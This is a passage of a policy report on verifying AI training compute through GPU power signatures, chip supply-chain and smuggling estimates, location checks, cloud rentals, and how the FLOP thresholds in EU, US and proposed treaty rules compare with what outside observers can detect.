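Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 doing permitted work, namely inference and idling. The software was given no examples of training and flagged anything that looked different from the permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a day of recordings with 188 short episodes of training among the inference, it detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

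This method needs recordings of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings of idling, the software signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. All the AI work used one small model with 168 million weights, so the result is less general than Gargiulo and Kulp's.

| Study | What it measures | Hardware | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | None (simulated) | 200 five-minute recordings of each kind | At least 96% of large runs caught, 1% false alarms |
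| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in a GPU's power cable | One H200 | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on the chip | Nine types of GPU | 1,404 runs, 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms |
| Kimpson | Current in a GPU's power cable | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |

Operators who disguise training can lower most of these detection rates, in the hardest cases to below half, but doing so usually makes training substantially slower or less efficient.

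A detector that makes few errors on one chip can still make many across a site. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs and no training would have about 300 GPUs wrongly flagged at any moment. Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours would become about 1,100 an hour across the same site. An inspector would have to look for groups of chips that stay flagged together, as the chips in a real run would, because many of the false alarms would come and go.

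### Fine-tuning

The chip-level studies are direct evidence about fine-tuning. All of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings are of existing models being trained further, including with LoRA. A probe on the right chip can probably recognize an ordinary fine-tuning job.

At the level of a whole site, the evidence comes only from the model. Kimpson and colleagues give fine-tuning a slower cycle than pretraining, between 0.3 and 0.7 Hz, or one cycle every 1.4 to 3.3 seconds. Power falls by about 80% in each cycle, compared with 30% for pretraining. The detector's frequency range covers these cycles, so a fine-tuning job that filled most of a site might be easier to detect than a pretraining run. But fine-tuning and pretraining frequencies overlap between 0.5 and 0.7 Hz, so frequency alone does not always distinguish them.

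Most fine-tuning jobs use only a small share of a large site's power. Kimpson and colleagues' comparison site, which the detector is supposed to pass as normal, includes four fine-tuning jobs and four small training runs, each using 1.25% of the AI power. At a site with 100 MW of AI power, that is 1.25 MW per job, more than three times what Gnani.AI used to fine-tune Evon. As calibrated, the detector would classify a site with eight such jobs as free of large training runs 99% of the time.

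The smallest share tested for the main run was 20% of the site's AI power. The detector caught every recording at that level, but the other 80% came from eight more training and fine-tuning jobs, each using 10%. The test therefore shows that the detector can recognize a site full of training, but provides little evidence that it could detect one modest run among chatbot workloads.

Runs quickly become harder to see as they get smaller, because the strength of a line in a spectrogram grows with the square of the power swing. A run using 1% of a site's power leaves a line 400 times weaker than a similar run using 20%. Evon's fine-tuning, at 0.37% of a 100 MW site's power, would leave a line about 2,900 times weaker than the 20% run.

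Small jobs would still be hard to find with probes on individual chips. A 100 MW site could hold 40,000 Blackwell GPUs. If one job used 256 of them, an inspector would have to check about 470 chips at random for a 95% chance of including one from the job. At a 3% false-alarm rate, the probes would also flag about 14 of the other chips by mistake. Rechecking would remove some of these errors, but the job might have finished by then.

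### Reinforcement learning

RL is harder to recognize because much of it is inference. The best public figures are from Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the average power of its GPUs at each stage:

| Stage | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620 to 649 watts |
| Fine-tuning | 560 to 660 watts |
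| RL, chips that generate rollouts | About 600 watts |
| RL, chips that update the weights | 130 to 220 watts |

A rollout chip's average power is close to a pretraining chip's, so a single average could not distinguish them. The chips that updated the weights drew far less because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, these chips accounted for 29% of the GPU-hours in RL but 12% of the energy. Morrison and colleagues describe generating rollouts as functionally identical to large-scale inference.

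If a whole site did nothing but this RL run, the part that behaves like training would be about an eighth of the load, less than the smallest share that Kimpson and colleagues tested. If the training chips update the weights every five minutes, that cycle has a frequency of about 0.003 Hz, a hundredth of the lowest frequency the detector covers. A faster cycle may appear while the chips process a batch of rollouts, but they are busy only a quarter of the time.

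Nobody appears to have published a power recording of a large RL run from a rack or facility meter. The nearest evidence is from smaller runs, measured at the GPUs. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a power trace of RL on one workstation GPU. The GPU averaged 200 to 300 watts, with regular spikes during the backward passes. This trace can't show how a cluster's power draw behaves, because a single GPU never has to wait for others.

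Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, measured a run on 32 H100s at Nvidia. Their graph gives the average power in each phase and omits the gaps between phases, so it can't show whether power follows a one-second cycle. The study does suggest that the arrangement of a run affects its power pattern. When the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and training on them, as in Evon's run, the whole cluster changes activity together. This might produce slow steps in a site's power draw, though no one has tested whether a meter could recognize them. Asynchronous RL, which does both at once on separate chips, would hide the steps.

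The same study shows that RL's power pattern can change for ordinary reasons. Sharma and colleagues built software that saves electricity by adjusting chip speeds during a run. It cut GPU energy by up to 16.9% for the same amount of training, with little slowdown. An inspector's recordings of RL could become outdated if an operator installed such software.

Probes on individual chips might do better. In an RL run, the chips that update the weights still perform the step that revealed training in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. If a run like Olmo 3's filled a site, 29% of the chips would be doing this work, and a random sample of ten chips would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Rahman and Tajdari tested ordinary RL. A probe on a rollout chip would probably indicate inference, which is correct, but would not show that a training run was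 using the output. If a developer puts the rollout chips at another site, as Cursor did for Composer 2, no measurement at that site would reveal the training.

### Permitted and forbidden runs

An agreement might allow fine-tuning and forbid large training runs, or allow training up to a certain number of FLOP. Recognizing that training is under way would not be enough to enforce either rule. The frequency of the power cycle depends on the model, the batch size, the hardware and how the developer divides the work, so it does not measure the run's size.

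Kimpson's method of comparing a chip with recordings of permitted work has the same problem. At a site that is allowed to fine-tune models, those recordings would have to include fine-tuning. In Kimpson's tests, adding enough training to the recordings made the software miss other training.

Total energy seems a natural way to estimate a run's size, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this idea on A100 GPUs. A meter measures

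total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

and an inspector who knows only the total can't work out the number of operations. The energy per operation changes with the number format, the data, the voltage of the chip and where in memory the data sits. The same electricity bill is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computation.

They expressed the uncertainty as the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power record could not rule out, as a share of the total the hardware could perform in that time. It ranged from 41% to 116%. The share can exceed 100% because undeclared work may use a faster number format than the declared work. When the inspector could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the uncertainty fell to 5.9%.

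Even 5.9% is a lot of computation at a large site. At full 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 result also held for H100s, the power record would leave about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained in the best case, roughly twice what it took to train the original GPT-4. Without the extra restrictions, it would leave more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained.

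## What chip supply-chain tracking shows

Analysts who track the supply chain count chips as they leave the factory and try to work out who has them now, whereas satellite searches and power meters start from a building. A complete register would cover 200 chips in an office basement as well as 400,000 on a gigawatt campus. The public records are much less complete, and they show who owns a chip more often than which building it is in.

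### Why a few companies' output is worth counting

Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking feasible because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on the same few suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. It also does most of the advanced packaging, a process called CoWoS that joins the logic to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

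Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of three inputs the leading chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025: TSMC's logic wafers, its packaging wafers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A finished chip needs all three, so the supply of each limits how many chips can be made. A Blackwell GPU, for example, combines two large pieces of logic with eight stacks of HBM, so 80,000 stacks are enough for at most 10,000 GPUs. If a company bought 120,000 stacks and declared 10,000 GPUs, an inspector would want to see either the 40,000 spare stacks or another 5,000 GPUs.

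Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could hide a factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex. A bigger problem is a country that makes chips openly but publishes little about them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing capacity, which is still a lot of chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that all Chinese-made AI chips so far total about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million. The estimate leaves out some smaller makers, such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have shipped at least 10,000 chips, because ChinaTalk could not find their chips' specifications.

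### From the factory to the data center

A chip changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. The table lists the record each step leaves and what an outsider can't learn from that record.

| Step | Record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes and packages the chip | Private production records, which analysts estimate from company accounts | Exact numbers of each chip |
| The designer, such as Nvidia, sells it | Quarterly revenue | The final owner, since the buyer may only assemble servers |
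| An assembler builds the server and sells it, sometimes through a distributor and a reseller | Invoices, and customs declarations at each border | Where the server goes after a resale |
| The owner installs it | The owner's inventory | Which building, unless the owner says |
| A customer rents it | The cloud company's bills | What the customer is computing |

Each resale is a chance to divert the chips. In an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds that most AI chips sold abroad are American designs made outside the United States, which makes it harder for American officials to notice or stop a diversion.

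There is also a delay between sale and installation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chip sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, and the chips may take weeks or months more to start running in a data center. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a one-month delay would leave about 670,000 H100e of TPUs alone sold but not yet running.

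Comparing records from two steps can expose a gap, as it did for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia then cataloged the company's servers and counted the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in five months. Nobody has publicly established where they are, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, describes a complex ownership structure in which Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

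### Who owns the chips

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited an Epoch AI total of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a group and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

These figures are probably in H100-equivalents (H100e), not physical chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) and ChinaTalk both give Epoch AI's total as about 20 million H100e. The difference matters to anyone searching for the hardware, because 3.36 million H100e would be only about 1.3 million Blackwell GPUs.

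Epoch AI's current figures show that ownership of AI computing capacity is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That should make most chips easier to trace, but the capacity sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the 29% held by others at the end of 2025 was more capacity than the 37% they held in early 2024.

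In October 2026, Epoch AI added a database that uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The database locates chips by country. The best public source for individual buildings is still Epoch AI's database of data centers, which is far less complete.

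The ownership estimates don't adjust for smuggling, which is a known source of error. A smuggled chip is still counted in the world total because the designer's revenue includes the sale, but the estimates assign it to the wrong owner, probably among the unidentified buyers outside China.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and estimates the total at about 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

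One calculation starts from chips that left legitimate channels. American indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, and two cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving Supermicro employees, account for nine tenths of them. In outline, Epoch AI then calculates

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

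The last factor matters most, since lowering it from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The other calculation starts from the market inside China, where reselling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers and gets a median estimate of 700,000 H100e.

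| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Forecast | 2026 only | 20,000 B300-equivalents, about 50,000 H100e | 2,000 to 100,000 B300-equivalents |

The three backward-looking estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure in the earliest estimate, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI used CNAS's method of counting dealers. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro allegations became public.

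The forecast for 2026 is much lower because China is expected to get most of its new computing capacity from Nvidia's H200, which American officials now license case by case. Buyers who can get chips legally have less reason to pay smugglers. The top of the forecast interval is still 50 times the bottom.

Customs statistics provide a check independent of indictments. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since countries can record the same goods differently when they travel through a third place such as Hong Kong, but it is still sizable and consistent with the criminal cases.

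Records of individual purchases can reveal much smaller quantities. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which at the same price would be about 750 H100e, or a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. A search like this can find a purchase large enough for a fine-tuning run, but it can't rule out others.

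### Which runs disappear in the error

At 35% utilization, a 90-day pretraining run needs about 190,000 H100e for 10^27 FLOP and 1,900 for 10^25 FLOP. The reinforcement learning runs that Mercor and Prime Intellect describe used about 200 chips. The table divides the uncertainty in each public chip count by these numbers to show how many runs of each kind would fit within it. Where the source gives an interval, the uncertainty is the interval's width.

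| Count | Uncertainty | 10^27 FLOP runs | 10^25 FLOP runs | 200-chip RL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips outside China with no major owner identified | 3.4 million H100e | 18 | 1,800 | 17,000 |
| All computing available to China (ChinaTalk) | 3 million H100e | 16 | 1,600 | 15,000 |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.3 million H100e | 7 | 690 | 6,600 |
| Chips smuggled to China in 2026 (forecast) | 245,000 H100e | 1.3 | 130 | 1,200 |
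| Chips at Huawei's Horinger site | 105,000 H100e | 0.6 | 55 | 530 |

Only the 10^27 FLOP run stands out in any of these counts, and only in the count for a single site, though it comes close in the 2026 smuggling forecast. Its chips are about 0.9% of the world total. An analyst would need a world count accurate to one part in 10,000 to notice the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run, and to one part in 100,000 to notice 200 chips.

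Single transactions on the Chinese market are already about this size. One dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, enough for the RL runs in the table. Another described an order for 2,000. If those were H100s, the buyer could finish a 10^25 FLOP pretraining run in under three months.

Legally purchased chips can also be enough for a 10^27 FLOP run. King reports that American licenses allow each Chinese customer up to 75,000 H200s, or 75,000 H100e, which could complete such a run in about seven and a half months. An analyst who counted every smuggled chip correctly could therefore still miss a run of that size.

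These are errors in public estimates, and a government with access to the companies' books would make much better ones. TSMC's and Nvidia's shipment records would remove most of the uncertainty about the total number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking would work for clusters of any size if inspectors followed each new chip from fabrication to installation, although stealing a few chips in transit would be easier than stealing many.

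Even a good register would have gaps, because chips fail and an operator could report working chips as broken. If owners wrote off 1% of a 20-million-H100e stock in a year and nobody checked the discarded chips, the scrap could include enough working chips for a 10^27 FLOP run. An error of 0.1% of the stock would leave enough chips untracked for ten runs of 10^25 FLOP or a hundred 200-chip RL runs. The problem is worse for existing chips, because a register that starts now can't show where smuggled chips went in 2024.

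### Checking where a chip is

Location checks can keep the register accurate after a sale. Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of electronic location tracking. They judged each method by whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

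In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, because congestion also causes delays. The check also depends on the key that identifies the chip staying secret. A smuggler who could copy the key might leave a different machine in Malaysia to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

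CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise says ping-based checks still have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with inspections.

American authorities have secretly placed location devices in chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in.

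Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, the main American bill to require location checks, in May 2025, but it had not become law as of December 5, 2026. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, so some version will probably become law.

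The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled in an interview that Nvidia's staff had told him the tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several methods that officials could have working in about a year.

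The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", and lets it choose among several types, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners can prepare for scheduled inspections, for instance by moving equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and random inspections at short notice would address it.

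The requirement would also apply only to chips exported or transferred abroad. The 72% of computing capacity in the United States would fall outside it, so the law would do little for an international agreement that covered American developers. A chip that answers every ping from its approved address may still be used for a forbidden run.

### Rented chips

When a developer rents computing capacity, Epoch AI's ownership data list it under the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the capacity they use, so ownership data alone would make these two leading developers look minor. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately, but only for five of the largest developers. For the rest, public information usually shows only which cloud company has the capacity.

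Supply-chain tracking leaves wide uncertainty about how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad. American rules restrict selling advanced chips to Chinese companies but generally allow them to rent the same chips in another country. King starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that American frontier developers use. After further deductions among the smaller owners, about 9 million H100e remain that Chinese customers could in principle have rented. Deals reported in the press total about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is closer to that than to 9 million. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million, with a 90% interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

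Chinese companies can probably use this capacity for large-scale training, because the chips in a pretraining run have to be close to one another but not to the customer. ChinaTalk doubts it, citing the delay in sending data over long distances, though a reader's comment on the article disputes this. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to use Nvidia chips in data centers there and bring the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking such media reports, according to Fortune (2025). No chip crossed a border for that job, so it would not have appeared in any count of smuggled or imported hardware.

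Post-training is especially easy to do on rented chips because the runs can be so small. Renting 200 H100s for a week costs about $67,000 at about $2 per chip-hour, and another customer may have used the same chips the week before. The cloud company's purchase records would look the same whether the customer was training a model, serving users or doing work unrelated to AI.

For rented chips, the relevant record is the cloud company's file on the customer, which shows who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long. The chip-hours billed limit how much training compute the customer could have used. A customer who rents 200 H100s for 30 days pays for 144,000 chip-hours, and even at full 8-bit speed those chips could perform only about 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining at 10^25 FLOP would take about 4 million chip-hours and cost $8 million, so a cloud company could easily pick out the invoice.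 A developer could split an RL run among several providers more easily than a pretraining run.

American cloud companies have no general duty to collect and report this information. The Biden administration proposed customer identity checks, or "know your customer" rules, in January 2024, but the government has not put them into effect, according to ChinaTalk. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include such checks, while most include a register of chip locations. Identity checks may also fail to establish who owns the company on the contract, a problem C4ADS had with Megaspeed.

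## Compute thresholds set against the detection limits

Laws and proposed treaties use FLOP to define which training runs they cover, while outside observers see buildings, megawatts and chips. Whether an observer could notice a forbidden run depends on how small a site could finish it in the time the developer is willing to wait. For most of the limits that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed, that site is too small for satellite searches to find reliably.

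### Limits in European and American law

European regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that total, or of it becoming known that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. A model that generates language, images or video starts to count as general-purpose at a much lower figure, roughly 10^23 FLOP. Enforcement of these rules began on August 2, 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), and the Commission can impose fines.

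How the EU treats post-training depends on who does it. Any later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then only for the modification. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields.

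Cursor would be well over the one-third limit. By the rough estimate given earlier, it used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model. The fallback limit, a third of 10^23 FLOP, is low enough to affect much smaller companies. Training on the scale of Evon's, at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, would exceed it.

California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications after the original run. New York adopted nearly the same wording when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's published bill defines a frontier developer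 as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. A company that lightly fine-tunes another company's 10^26 FLOP model therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

The amendment also narrowed New York's law. The original version covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, reports that legislators removed this provision, so a distilled model must now pass 10^26 itself to be covered.

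Neither state has a separate limit for post-training. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law that California adopted includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

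All these laws rely on developers to count their own FLOP and report themselves. In New York, a large developer that fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Outsiders can check the count only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training compute is over the 10^26 FLOP limit and that the newer GPT-5's is under it.

### Limits in proposed agreements

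Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they compared. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licenses above 10^25.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. Chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100e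 could operate only in declared, monitored facilities.

The separate limit for post-training covers existing models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can withdraw published weights, but an agreement could still forbid large modifications. Scher and colleagues therefore count any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training, including continued pretraining. They also count every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can't halve its counted compute by using less precise numbers.

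Miotti and Aguirre would also limit the speed of a cluster. Miotti's ban starts at 10^19 FLOP/s, which is about 2,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs at their 8-bit peak, or 5 MW of facility power. At 35% utilization, a cluster that fast would take nine years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's ban starts at 10^20 FLOP/s, and a cluster just under that limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in 11 months. Under the lower limit, inspectors would have far more time to notice a violation, but they would have to find sites half the size of those that satellite searches have reliably recognized.

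### The smallest site that reaches each limit

The next table converts the limits into site sizes, with the number of GPUs and the facility power in each cell. It applies the earlier formulas to GB200 chips running at 35% of their 8-bit peak speed, with a PUE of 1.2.

| Limit | Who set or proposed it | 90-day run | One-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and Aguirre (ban) | 73,000; 180 MW | 18,000; 45 MW |
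| 10^26 | California and New York | 7,300; 18 MW | 1,800; 4.5 MW |
| 3 × 10^25 | California's vetoed SB 1047 (fine-tuning) | 2,200; 5.5 MW | 540; 1.4 MW |
| 10^25 | EU (systemic risk), Al Ramiah (ban) | 730; 1.8 MW | 180; 450 kW |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | EU (modifying a systemic-risk model of unknown compute) | 240; 610 kW | 60; 150 kW |
| 10^24 | Scher (ban) | 73; 180 kW | 18; 45 kW |
| 10^23 | Scher (post-training ban), EU (general-purpose model) | 8; 20 kW | 2; 5 kW |
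| 10^22 | Scher (approval) | 1; 2.5 kW | 1; 2.5 kW |

The 10^27 FLOP threshold is the only one that requires a site larger than 10 MW on both schedules. Satellite searches can find sites down to roughly that size. Whether the 10^26 threshold requires a larger site depends on how long the developer is willing to train. A 10 MW site performs about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so it would take about five and a half months to reach 10^26.

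A 10^25 FLOP run stays below 10 MW even on pessimistic assumptions. If the developer used 16-bit numbers and reached only 15% utilization, the site for a 90-day run would need 8.6 MW instead of 1.8 MW. The same assumptions would raise the power needed for a one-year 10^26 FLOP run from 4.5 to 21 MW, so the result for the state laws is less certain.

A 10^23 FLOP fine-tuning run is far too small to find from outside, however the developer schedules it. Finishing in three days would take about 560 H100s or 220 GB200 GPUs, and either would draw less than 1 MW. RL needs more hardware for the same FLOP. At 5% to 20% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, 10^23 FLOP of RL would occupy 26 to 100 GB200 GPUs for 90 days and draw 65 to 260 kW. An RL run at the EU's 10^25 limit would need 6.5 to 26 MW, but its developer could spread the chips that generate rollouts across several sites.

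The 10 MW figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors couldn't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A site at the top of that range could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 2 × 10^27 in a year, so it could break even the most permissive ban in the table.

### Newer chips fit more training into 10 MW

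Because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt, the amount of training that fits under the satellite limit keeps growing.

| Chip | GPUs at a 10 MW site | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5,700 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 290 days |
| GB200 | 4,000 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 166 days |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 47 days |

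A 90-day run at the California and New York compute threshold needs about 32 MW on H100s, 18 MW on GB200s and 5 MW on Rubin chips. With Rubin, the newest generation, the power needed fell below the satellite detection limit, although the wording of the laws did not change.

The FLOP available from 10 MW rose about sixfold, or 1.6-fold a year, between the H100, which reached customers in late 2022, and Rubin in 2026. Epoch AI's growth figures for the largest sites imply a slightly slower rate, about 1.4-fold a year. At these rates, a 10 MW site's output would increase tenfold in five to six and a half years. Much of the gain from the H100 to Rubin comes from 8-bit arithmetic. A developer that still trains in 16 bits would have gained only 2.8-fold.

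Better algorithms add to the problem by cutting the FLOP needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of fixed ability would fall more than fourfold a year. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP and 180 MW today would need less than 10 MW in about two years. Scher and colleagues say progress can also come in jumps, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold reduction by itself.

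To keep covering the same abilities, a regulator has to keep lowering the FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues say the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch would also shrink by a factor of three each year. From their starting point of 16 H100e, it would fall below one H100 after three years and to about one gaming graphics card after five. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

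### Pretraining across many small sites

A developer might also stay below the satellite limit by dividing one pretraining run among several sites. The 73,000 GB200 GPUs for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would fit in 19 sites of just under 10 MW. The difficulty is communication between sites, because in ordinary pretraining the chips share an adjustment for every weight at every step. For a model with a trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, that is 2 terabytes per step, or 16,000 gigabits per second if each step takes one second.

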